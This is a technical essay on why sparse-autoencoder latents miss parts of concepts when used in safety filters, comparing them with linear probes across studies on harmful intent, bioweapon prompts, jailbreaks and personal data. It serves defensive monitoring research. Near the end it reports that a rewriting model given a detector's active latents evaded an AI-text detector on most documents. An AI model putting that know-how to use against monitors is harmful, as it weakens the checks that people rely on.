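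The developer can confirm this with ablation, by removing only the latent's component along the probe's direction and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If the latent has absorbed the concept, removing this small component should end the latent's effect on the concept and leave the rest of the latent nearly intact. For a split-off latent, the same step removes a large part of the latent. The test needs a behaviour that depends on the concept, such as naming a first letter, and a filter for personal data may have no obvious behaviour to test. Dividing the probe's score still works there, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

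A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, like the one in the two-feature example, may also be a clue, and finding it requires no labels. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch, though they warn that it can have other causes.

The developer has to check that a candidate latent fires on the missed cases, because neither its direction nor its list of examples is enough by itself. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with known artificial features in which 22 matched latents with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present in a well-trained dictionary, and as many as 17 failed to fire in a damaged one.

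*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests the assumption that a latent that fires with a concept also affects how the model handles that concept. The study trained TopK SAEs on four layers of small Pythia models and selected the 150 latents in each that were most strongly associated with a particular next token. It then removed each latent's contribution on text not used to select them. For 45% of the latents it could evaluate, removal hurt prediction of the associated token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. The association is clearly informative, but more than half of the evaluated latents did not pass this stronger test, though some of those may have effects too small for it to detect.

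A latent can help a filter even if it doesn't affect the model's output. But a latent for something that only tends to appear alongside the concept, such as bank letterheads, could stop firing when the same details appear in a chat message. The developer should test such a latent on every format in the list before adding it.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Chosen latents fire too weakly | Lower their thresholds, or take the maximum over tokens |
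| Not linearly readable at this layer | Try another layer or a nonlinear classifier, or check the text directly |
| Dropped by the dictionary | Add a probe on raw activations or the residual, or train the SAE on text from the weak part |
| Splitting | Add the missing latents |
| Absorption | Add the absorbing latents if they rarely fire on harmless text; otherwise use a nested dictionary or a probe |
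| No dedicated latent | Fit weights to a larger set of latents, or train the SAE on text from the weak part |

Gaps caused by splitting are usually the easiest to repair, because each missing latent covers a recognisable part of the concept. Gaps caused by absorption are harder to repair. In the first-letter tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the absorbing latents were mostly for individual words or word stems. Each typically accounted for about 1% of the cases that the general latent missed, and together they accounted for 50% to 71%. Closing even half of such a gap could require adding dozens of latents, each with its own false alarms. A probe on raw activations would then be simpler, if the developer has enough labelled examples.

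Some repairs don't need a latent detector. If the model represents a passport number only as a string of digits, a rule that looks for the right number of digits near the word "passport" may do better than any probe.

After a repair, the developer needs new examples of the weak part, because the old ones were used to build the detector. The other parts need to be tested again too, because adding latents to close a gap could make the detector miss more examples of them if the developer then raises the thresholds to bring false alarms back down. Zhang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their experiments on Imagenette, where choosing latents that better excluded unfamiliar inputs raised the error on familiar data from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU dictionaries and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK ones.

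### Why general scores don't certify coverage

Dictionaries often come with scores for reconstruction, interpretability and concept detection. These scores can help a developer choose which dictionary to try, but they are averages over many latents or concepts, so a dictionary can score well while missing most of what the developer needs to detect.

Some of them aren't reliable even as general scores. Chanin audited six evaluations from *SAEBench* by repeating them on the same dictionary, following them through training, and comparing them with known features in artificial data. Two did badly enough that the audit recommends against using them:

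- *Spurious correlation removal* trains a deliberately biased classifier and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents behind it are off. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms the probe for that class more than the others. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true features.

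When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained dictionary scored better than a fully trained one.

The most reliable of the six was a version of k-sparse probing on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. With five latents, an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two single runs was enough to be meaningful, while the older version, with five datasets and one latent, required 0.035. But probing scores can reach their ceiling too early. In the artificial data, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained dictionary, although the dictionaries' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

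Korznikov and colleagues asked how much these scores depend on what a dictionary has learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the usual way, along with three kinds of control. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, one did the same with its encoder directions, and one let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. Everything else in the controls still trained normally. They summarise the results as follows:

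| Score | Trained dictionary | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts firing | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent for a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.03 difference in single-latent accuracy is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers meaningful between two single runs. The controls probably succeeded because, among more than 70,000 random directions, some will line up with almost any broad concept by chance.

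The trained dictionaries still did better in most comparisons, and in a later layer of Gemma their lead in single-latent accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08. Shi and colleagues also point out that when Makelov and colleagues used latents to control which name GPT-2 Small gave, a dictionary with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a latent represents its concept.

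The description test's design also explains why it can't reveal a coverage gap. For each latent, the test used 50 passages on which the latent fired and 50 random passages on which it didn't, and a language model had to use the description to tell the two groups apart. Passages that the latent wrongly misses belong in the second group, but if the concept is rare, a random sample will rarely include any. A latent for passport numbers that missed every French passport could still get a perfect score.

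Random controls are more useful when the developer applies them to the filter itself. The developer can build the same filter from a dictionary with a frozen random decoder and compare recall on each part of the concept at the same false positive rate. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries in about 12 hours on one GPU, so the check is practical for a mid-sized model. If the trained dictionary does no better than the random one on passport numbers, its latents for them are probably chance matches, even if their labels mention passport numbers.

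## Tests on harmful and restricted content

Spelling tasks and artificial data show how gaps arise, but developers mostly want to know whether latents can detect the content that filters are meant to catch, which several teams have tested since 2024. A test measures a coverage gap directly only if it reports recall on an identifiable part of the concept, such as one language or one kind of personal data, along with the false positive rate. Most of these studies instead give one score for a whole test set, so a low score suggests a gap but doesn't show where it is.

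### Requests about biological weapons

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues compared latents with raw activations in the same preliminary work where they found the academic-formatting flaw. They trained one classifier on each, using the same middle layer, first in a small 18-layer model and then in Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million latents. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic sets and one set written by people.

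On the synthetic sets, latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations, provided the classifier used each latent's maximum over the prompt. Adding biology text to the dictionary's training data raised scores on every set except the human-written one. On that set, latents did slightly worse than raw activations in Sonnet. A filter's real input mostly comes from people, so this small deficit may matter more than the latents' advantage on synthetic text.

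The best result for latents came from prompts that the team had translated into several languages or converted into other encodings. With a dictionary trained on 90% biology text, the latent classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, a wider margin than on the original prompts. In one example, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into text-message shorthand changed the raw-activation classifier's classification but not the latent classifier's.

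An AUC of 0.96 sounds close to perfect, but it leaves room for a sizeable gap. Suppose that a share *m* of the harmful prompts score no differently from harmless ones, and that the classifier ranks all the others above every harmless prompt. A prompt from the first group outscores a random harmless prompt half the time, so

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.96 is therefore compatible with complete failure on 8% of the harmful prompts, and 0.90 with complete failure on 20%. Those prompts could all be in one language or be scattered, or the errors could come mostly from harmless prompts that look dangerous. Bricken and colleagues give a single figure for all languages and encodings, so the result shows that latents generalised better overall but does not measure any particular gap.

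The team also trained a separate classifier on the SAE residual and gave its predicted probability to the main classifier as an extra input. Where latents had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap. The residual alone also did about as well as the latents or the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suspect that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves a trace of each active latent in the residual. If so, the improvement is only weak evidence that the residual contained concepts the dictionary lacked.

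### Harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much worse result for latents in March 2025. Their detectors had to recognise harmful requests, whether or not the model refused them. The detectors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and were trained on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some prompts and put others inside harmless tasks so that they only looked harmful. A further 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

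| Detector | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training set | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions | Within 0.003 of the raw probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the raw probe |

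The original dictionaries were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, and the team wondered whether these dictionaries lacked concepts specific to chat. Further training on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training from scratch on chat did no better, and neither did adding the harmful prompts themselves to the SAE's training data. Adding them should have helped if the dictionary lacked latents only because such prompts were rare. The team doesn't rule rarity out, because they think these comparisons may have been too noisy to show a real difference.

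The reconstruction probe is the most useful part of the study for understanding coverage because it doesn't depend on choosing latents. On prompts like the training data, using reconstructions lowered the AUC by almost nothing. On new kinds of prompt, it lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 after chat training. By the formula above, a probe with an AUC of about 0.95 could fail completely on roughly 10% of the harmful prompts, compared with 0.2% for the probe on raw activations.

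Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but the probe was trained on reconstructions of the training prompts and may have learned a direction that works only for those. The reconstructions of the new prompts could still contain enough information for a different probe. Training a probe on some of those reconstructions and testing it on the rest would show whether they do.

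### What might have gone wrong

The team had expected a probe with a few latents to generalise better than a dense one, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They offer four explanations for the opposite result and guess that several apply at once:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Even a perfect dictionary would then need many latents to detect it.
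- It may be a simple combination, but the dictionary doesn't represent the component concepts cleanly. Splitting and absorption would both have this effect.
- Some components may have no latent at all, so the probe has to approximate them with the latents available.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as the relevant concepts, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

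The second and third would produce coverage gaps of the kinds described earlier, but the study doesn't report recall separately for each kind of harmful request, which could have confirmed this. The fourth had already affected the experiment. By inspecting latents, the team discovered that the harmful training prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They corrected such differences before the final comparison, and this probably helped the linear probe as well.

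In the comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than a dense probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. A fairer test would have a person choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

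Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse performance, but such a clear difference suggested that the dictionary lacked the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. Other failed applications, and faults such as absorption and missing features, also contributed to Nanda's wider loss of confidence in SAEs.

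I think Marks is right about the sparse probes, but the objection doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which could use everything the dictionary preserved.

Another commenter suggested that the model might have a concept of "schmarmful" intent, close but not identical to harmful intent. A latent could track this concept perfectly and still not match the human labels on the prompts. These mismatches would be a coverage gap in a detector, even though the dictionary had captured the model's concept correctly. The developer would have to combine the latent with others or train a probe on the labels that the policy requires.

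### Why the two teams got different results

Smith and colleagues suggest that pooling might explain the difference between the two tasks. In their task, Gemma seems to gather the evidence of harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn, so taking the maximum over the prompt added little. In the biology task, the evidence may be spread through the text, and taking the maximum helped latents a great deal.

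The strength of the raw-activation probe probably matters at least as much. Its AUC was 0.999 on DeepMind's new prompts, which left latents almost no room to outperform it. Its AUC was only 0.90 on Anthropic's translated prompts, so latents had room to score higher there.

The concepts also differed. Prompts about biological weapons mention concrete subjects such as pathogens, and a dictionary trained mostly on biology text is likely to have latents for many of them, whereas harmful intent can involve any subject. Anthropic's classifier could also use the whole dictionary, subject to an L1 penalty, while DeepMind's sparse probes used at most 50 latents. Translating a request changes its words but keeps its subject, while a new jailbreak surrounds the request with unrelated text.

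The disagreement is smaller on Anthropic's human-written prompts alone, where raw activations performed slightly better in Sonnet. Neither team ran the other's task, so it is unclear from this evidence how much each difference contributed.

### Personal data in production

Goodfire's personal-data detector for Rakuten is the strongest practical result for latents. The team trained it on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data, then tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. The dictionary had 32,768 latents for layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. On the real messages, the latent classifier had higher recall than classifiers on raw activations, including versions with attention pooling. It also reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same language model to find the personal data.

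A smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched the latents when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat them when covering half of an item was enough. The latent detector therefore flagged less than half of an item's tokens more often than the classifier did. In those cases, a filter that removed only the flagged tokens would leave most of the item in the message.

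Goodfire breaks down one set of results by language, and latents beat raw activations on Japanese and mixed text but not on English. This almost measures coverage directly, but the comparison used text like the training data instead of real messages, and the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE. The main recall figures combine all four kinds of personal data, so a gap in one kind might not show.

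Goodfire had not expected latents to do better, and suggests that less feature splitting may be one reason. Its dictionary had 8 latents for every dimension of the activations, while earlier studies mostly used 32. Goodfire expects the larger ratio to cause more splitting and worse generalisation when there are few labelled examples. This fits how splitting works, since a small training set may contain no examples for some of the narrower latents. But latents also did better in Goodfire's Japanese test, where the dictionary had a ratio of 32, though that test did not involve a shift to real messages.

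Goodfire's other proposed reasons are just as plausible. Moving from synthetic to real messages may be a bigger change than earlier studies tested, the detector labels single tokens instead of whole prompts, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese. An experiment that varied only the dictionary's width would show whether feature splitting contributed much to the result.

### Harmful prompts from an unseen source

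In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets they weren't trained on, and didn't find the advantage for latents that Goodfire had found. The 18 datasets had 105,000 prompts in total, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in other material, and harmless text. Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

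On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On unseen datasets, its AUC fell to 0.912, and a classifier on latents had an AUC of only 0.838. By the earlier formula, detectors with those last two AUCs could fail completely on about 18% and 32% of the malicious prompts, respectively. The latents came from an earlier layer than the raw activations, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since raw activations from the earlier layer did about as well as those from the later one.

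The main problem is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from latents, compared with 89% from raw activations.

To find the latents responsible, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and compared each latent's weight with its original weight:

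$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w*ⱼ is latent *j*'s weight in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is missing. A value near 1 means the latent is useful whichever dataset is missing. A value far below 1 means its usefulness depends on one dataset, and Fomin calls such latents shortcuts. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts, depending on the model.

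This measure can mislead when a concept has split. Suppose only one dataset contains requests for bank details, and the dictionary has a latent for exactly those requests. Without that dataset, the latent's weight falls to almost zero, so it counts as a shortcut although it detects real cases. Fomin uses the measure to improve explanations of individual flags, but a developer who used it to delete latents could remove the only one that covers a rare part of the concept.

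Fomin's results for single datasets come closer to measuring a gap, because accuracy equals recall when every prompt in a dataset is malicious. On one collection of harmful requests, a probe on raw activations from the last layer had 43% accuracy when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the final token before the model's reply. On another dataset, accuracy was 71% at the first position and 29% at the second. A detector that reads only one of these positions could therefore have a serious gap, whichever it reads. These differences can't come from the dictionary, because the probe used raw activations.

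Results can also vary widely between benchmarks when a filter uses only a few latents. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, read latents from Qwen3Guard, a language model that its developers trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They scored each latent by the difference between its average activation on unsafe and safe examples, divided by the sum of its standard deviations on the two groups. The filter adds up the activations of the top 32, weighted by these scores, and stops the reply when the total passes a threshold. Here are its F1 scores and those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard itself:

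| Test set | Filter built on latents | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 88.9 | 75.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| SafeRLHF, replies | 88.8 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails, replies | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 82.9 | 85.1 |

The filter averages 84.3 on replies, against 77.7 for Qwen3Guard, but its whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard scores higher on the other two sets. Fang and colleagues chose the latents using examples from public safety benchmarks, which may have helped the filter match how some of those benchmarks label borderline text.

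They also say that the examples don't have to cover every unsafe category, as long as there are enough to average out irrelevant content. That seems too optimistic for a split concept, since ranking can't find a latent for a category that is missing from the examples. Dividing by the standard deviations gives latents for rare categories a better chance than a plain difference in means, but they may still not rank above less specific latents. If a category makes up 5% of the unsafe examples, and its latent has an activation of 1 on 95% of those and on 0.2% of the safe ones, the latent scores about 0.18. A vague latent with an activation of 1 on 30% of unsafe and 15% of safe examples also scores about 0.18.

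Fang and colleagues measure precision and recall separately for violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning. They test each latent as a detector on its own, and latents with higher selection scores tend to detect particular categories better. This is good evidence that useful latents exist for the four categories. The tests don't measure the recall of all 32 latents together on each category, or on a category that the developer left out when choosing the latents.

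### Looking at separate parts

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for as many safety-related latents as possible. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using text about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, and prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a concept and the other left it out but was otherwise worded as similarly as possible. They kept the latents that responded much more to the query with the concept, then used a language model to describe them. This produced 1,758 latents with descriptions.

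The number depended strongly on sparsity. The dictionaries below all had 20,480 latents and reconstructed the output of the same feed-forward block, one of the parts that adds information to the residual stream:

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

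A developer who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would have found nothing to build a filter on. Weng and colleagues think that, as dictionaries become denser, fewer latents represent small areas of meaning such as safety.

But more latents may not mean better coverage. Some of the 1,160 may divide up concepts that the 366 already covered. The search also required each latent to respond to a minimum share of the queries about a concept, so it may have left out latents for rare cases. The table can help researchers decide where to look for latents, but measuring recall requires a separate test.

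The team came closer to such a test by asking the model about 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recording three relevant latents. The model identified one of the sites as adult with high confidence, but all three latents barely fired. This is direct evidence of a gap, because the model's answers show that it had the information. However, the result covers only one site, and the team can't say whether other latents carried the information or the model's internal association was weak. A probe on raw activations at the same tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

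In another case, Weng and colleagues compared a harmful request in English with a translation. With the translation, one relevant latent's activation fell from 0.62 to zero and another's from 0.47 to 0.18, and the model complied instead of refusing. They attribute this to the model's weaker understanding of the concept in the second language. If they are right, a probe on raw activations might miss the request too, and adding latents wouldn't close the gap.

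The best breakdown by component comes from a monitor for seven ordinary business topics, such as healthcare and customer service. Mallagundla and Patel designed it to detect when an assistant strays from its permitted subjects. They kept 150 latents from each of ten layers and compared ways of choosing them. One method chose the latents with the largest total activation, and another used labels to find those that differed most between topics.

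They then ran the monitors on replies that Gemma 3 4B had written to prompts about one or more topics, and counted how often a monitor assigned at least a tenth of the tokens to every requested topic. For one type of classifier, this happened in 34% of replies with the first rule and 81% with the second. Gemma's replies sometimes left out a requested topic, so neither figure is a true recall. But both monitors were run on the same replies, so the difference must come from the monitors. Even 1,500 latents that fire strongly overall can evidently leave whole topics poorly covered.

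### The same request in different surroundings

A detector can also recognise a request in one message and miss it in another. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compared how latents respond when a request stays the same but its context, format, punctuation or wording changes. Across 27 public SAEs for eight language models, changes to context or format had larger consistent effects on latents than small edits to punctuation or words.

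They then trained linear classifiers on latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using 1,200 prompts for training and 300 for the final test. They kept the classifiers fixed while they varied the test prompts. Because the classifiers are linear, the change in a prompt's score is exactly the sum of each latent's weight times its change in activation:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta f_j$$

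A latent with a large weight may matter little if its activation hardly changes. A latent with a weight of 2 moves the score by 0.02 if its activation changes by 0.01, while one with a weight of 0.5 moves it by 0.3 if its activation changes by 0.6. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents per prompt whose activations changed substantially and in a consistent direction. On new variations, these latents contributed about 11 times as much to the change in score as other latents with similar weights in Gemma, and about 17 times as much in Llama.

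These latents also helped predict which prompts would fail. Mei and Ma called a prompt a repeated failure if the classifier got the original right but at least two of ten new variations wrong. In Gemma, the original score's distance from the threshold predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.863. Adding the effect of the selected latents on five other variations raised the AUC to 0.935. In Llama, it rose from 0.901 to 0.958. A developer could use the method to decide which prompts to test in more forms. But the failures include both false alarms and missed harmful prompts, so the AUCs don't measure recall for any one context or format.

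The selected latents accounted for 43% of the total effect in Gemma and 56% in Llama. The rest was spread over many other latents, so replacing a few would probably fix only part of the problem. The changes tested were also fixed in advance, so a detector that handles them well may still fail against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

A latent that does not fire in a new context may still be useful. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tested classifiers that separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that Gemma 2 2B refused. One used the activations of all 2,301 latents that fired on the prompts. Another used only 50 latents, but described each by how well the model's activation aligned with its encoder direction, how far the model suppressed it, and how critical it was in ablation tests. The second classifier scored 0.788, 12 points higher than the first. Some of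 the improvement could come from the ablation tests, which provide information that ordinary activations don't. Tillman and Mossing found little benefit from using latents' scores before the cutoff, so a developer should check whether those scores help on the missed cases before making the detector more complicated.

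## When to use latents and when to use a linear probe

The tests on harmful content give conflicting results partly because most cover one or two tasks, and a single task can favour either kind of detector. Two larger studies from early 2025 compared latents with supervised methods on hundreds of ordinary concepts, such as whether a place is in Italy or whether a headline ran on the front page, and the supervised methods did better in both.

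### Ordinary named concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested what a developer would gain by adding latents to their existing tools. For each of 113 datasets, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations from Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and kept whichever did best on validation examples. They then added latent classifiers to the candidates, selected again in the same way, and compared the two winners on test examples. Choosing winners by test score instead would favor classifiers that did well on those examples by chance.

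With plentiful, balanced data, the selection picked latents for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe on thousands of raw numbers might overfit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Latents did better on some datasets, but they didn't help on average in any of these conditions.

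Latents also tended to do worse when the test text differed from the training text. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. A reader couldn't guess this coverage gap from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors".

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a linear probe. The main tests all used one layer, which the team chose because raw-activation classifiers did best there on average. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, a probe can still combine many weakly related signals, while a classifier limited to 16 or 128 latents may not be able to. A respondent accepted this in principle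 but expected it to make little difference. Someone building a filter can avoid the problem by trying several layers for each concept.

The second study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), is a benchmark that uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly detects it. A language model helped write 144 training texts and about 72 test texts per concept. Some of the negative test texts were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense.

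One of the supervised methods, difference in means, is even simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones and uses the result as the detector's direction:

$$w = \overline{a}^{\,\text{positive}} - \overline{a}^{\,\text{negative}}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot a$$

The average AUCs were:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
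| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Best single latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| The latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The last row shows the risk of picking latents by their descriptions. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes most of the gap between latents and probes, so the gap is largely due to the descriptions. Wu and colleagues say that these often name single tokens and miss broader ideas. The remaining difference is small, and the benchmark probably isn't very demanding, since counting words does almost as well as the best latent. The ranking changed little when the team added enough negative texts to make positives about 1% of the total.

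### The case for latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report the opposite result on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, tasks closer to what filters do. They sum each latent's activations over all the tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and train a logistic regression on the whole dictionary. On multilingual toxicity, this classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for classifiers limited to a few selected latents. It kept its lead when trained on less data.

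If a detector uses the whole dictionary, no selection step can leave out one of a split concept's latents, but the detector needs much more computation than a linear probe. A dictionary of 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B takes about 470 million multiplications per token, roughly 5% of the computation needed to run the model, while a linear probe takes 3,584.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. The latent classifier draws on every token, while the raw-activation probe reads only the last one.

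Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using latents beat those using raw activations 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised that to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation classifiers could also use every token, through attention pooling. Replacing the pooled latents with zeros and ones, as Gallifant and colleagues do, made the results worse. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the tasks and the ways of selecting latents, and leave the question for future work.

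A probe can read every token without attention pooling too. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, score each token separately and keep only the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \,(w \cdot a_t)$$

This method takes the maximum of a score for one concept, unlike taking the maximum of each raw number, which did badly in the biological weapons tests. On a dataset of emotions in text, it gave an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for averaging over tokens and 0.21 for the last token. Across text and image datasets, the method beat the best alternative by up to 14 points.

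The best thresholds usually included only the strongest 5% to 10% of the tokens where the concept was present, since weaker scores were hard to distinguish from noise. Latents were also competitive detectors in these tests, but the choice of threshold mattered less for them. Goldberg and colleagues think SAE training already removes much of the weak activity. If so, a probe with better pooling can get some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to latents. Better pooling doesn't explain every case where latents did better, though, because Goodfire's latents had higher recall on real messages than raw-activation classifiers that used attention pooling.

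The other argument for latents is that people affected by a decision may need to know the reason for it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this to detectors of AI-written text, which schools and journals use to accuse people of cheating. The team trained one detector by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B for the task, and others by fitting a logistic regression to latents from four layers. They then tested all of them on text like the training data and on a separate test set:

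| Detector | AUC, familiar text | AUC, new text | Recall on new text at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.998 | 0.856 | 53% |
| Latents of the original model, public SAEs | 0.971 | 0.942 | 82% |
| Latents of the original model, SAEs trained further on the task's text | 0.978 | 0.959 | 89% |
| Latents of the fine-tuned model | 0.995 | 0.831 | 48% |

The gain on new text is large, but it seems to come more from the choice of model than from the SAE. Latents from the fine-tuned model generalise as badly as that model does, while latents from the original model generalise well. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model already represents "AI text" in a linearly separable way. A linear probe on its raw activations might then do equally well, so crediting the latents with the gain would require comparing them with such a probe.

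Knowing what the detector relies on is more useful here than knowing its accuracy. On a collection of peer reviews, almost every detector scored perfectly, a suspicious result. One influential latent fired on double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. An auditor can decide whether a habit like that is a fair reason to accuse someone, but might never have learned of it from a fine-tuned model.

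But requiring readable explanations can reduce coverage. The team discarded every latent whose description predicted its firing poorly. This hardly changed recall on new text for the SAEs with further training, but for the public SAEs, recall fell from 82% to 61% of AI-written documents. The remaining descriptions can also lead a reviewer to believe that the detector covers cases it misses. About half of those the team checked were too broad, such as a description saying that a latent fires on "Tom" when it fires only on "Tom" after "Hello".

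A detector's readable reasons also help people who want to evade it. When a rewriting model was simply asked to make AI-written text sound more human, the verdict changed on at most 8.7% of documents. When the model also received the detector's list of active latents, three times, the verdict changed on 60% to 100% of documents. For restricted content, it therefore seems wise to show the reasons to reviewers but not to the people sending messages.

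For a concept that the developer can name and label, this evidence favours starting with a linear probe that reads every token. This holds even when labels are few, since latents brought no average gain with very little training data. Latents are worth testing alongside the probe when real messages will differ a lot from the training set, as they did at Rakuten, or when someone has to justify each flag. Rakuten's filter uses latents, while the deception and jailbreak screens mentioned by Mallagundla and Patel use raw activations.

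### Known categories with unknown parts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the choice depends on whether the concept is known in advance. SAEs have done worse than simple baselines at detection and steering, where users start with a known concept, such as mentions of dogs. They have done better at finding unknown concepts. In one such task, researchers wanted to know which concepts in news headlines predicted reader engagement. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researchers keep those that predict engagement.

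One reason for the difference is that an SAE's reconstruction loses information. But a classifier trained on few labels might still do better with less information in a more convenient form, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether it would.

The better reason is that a latent's misses harm detection more than the search for ideas. If a latent for surprise fires on only half of the surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses the other half. But a researcher looking for ideas can read the latent's description, label the headlines for surprise directly, and check whether surprise predicts engagement. The labeling and the check don't use the latent, so its poor recall does no harm. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs must fail on known concepts, and they cite some positive results.

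Restricted content can include both known and unknown concepts. The developer knows the category, such as personal data, but may not know all of its parts. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer, even if they would recognise it at once. Passport numbers are unknown to a developer who left them off the list. The argument therefore supports using latents to look for missing parts of the category, then another method to detect them.

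Searching the latents works less well for the rarest parts of a concept, which may have no latents. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, and a developer still needs the written policy and reports from users.

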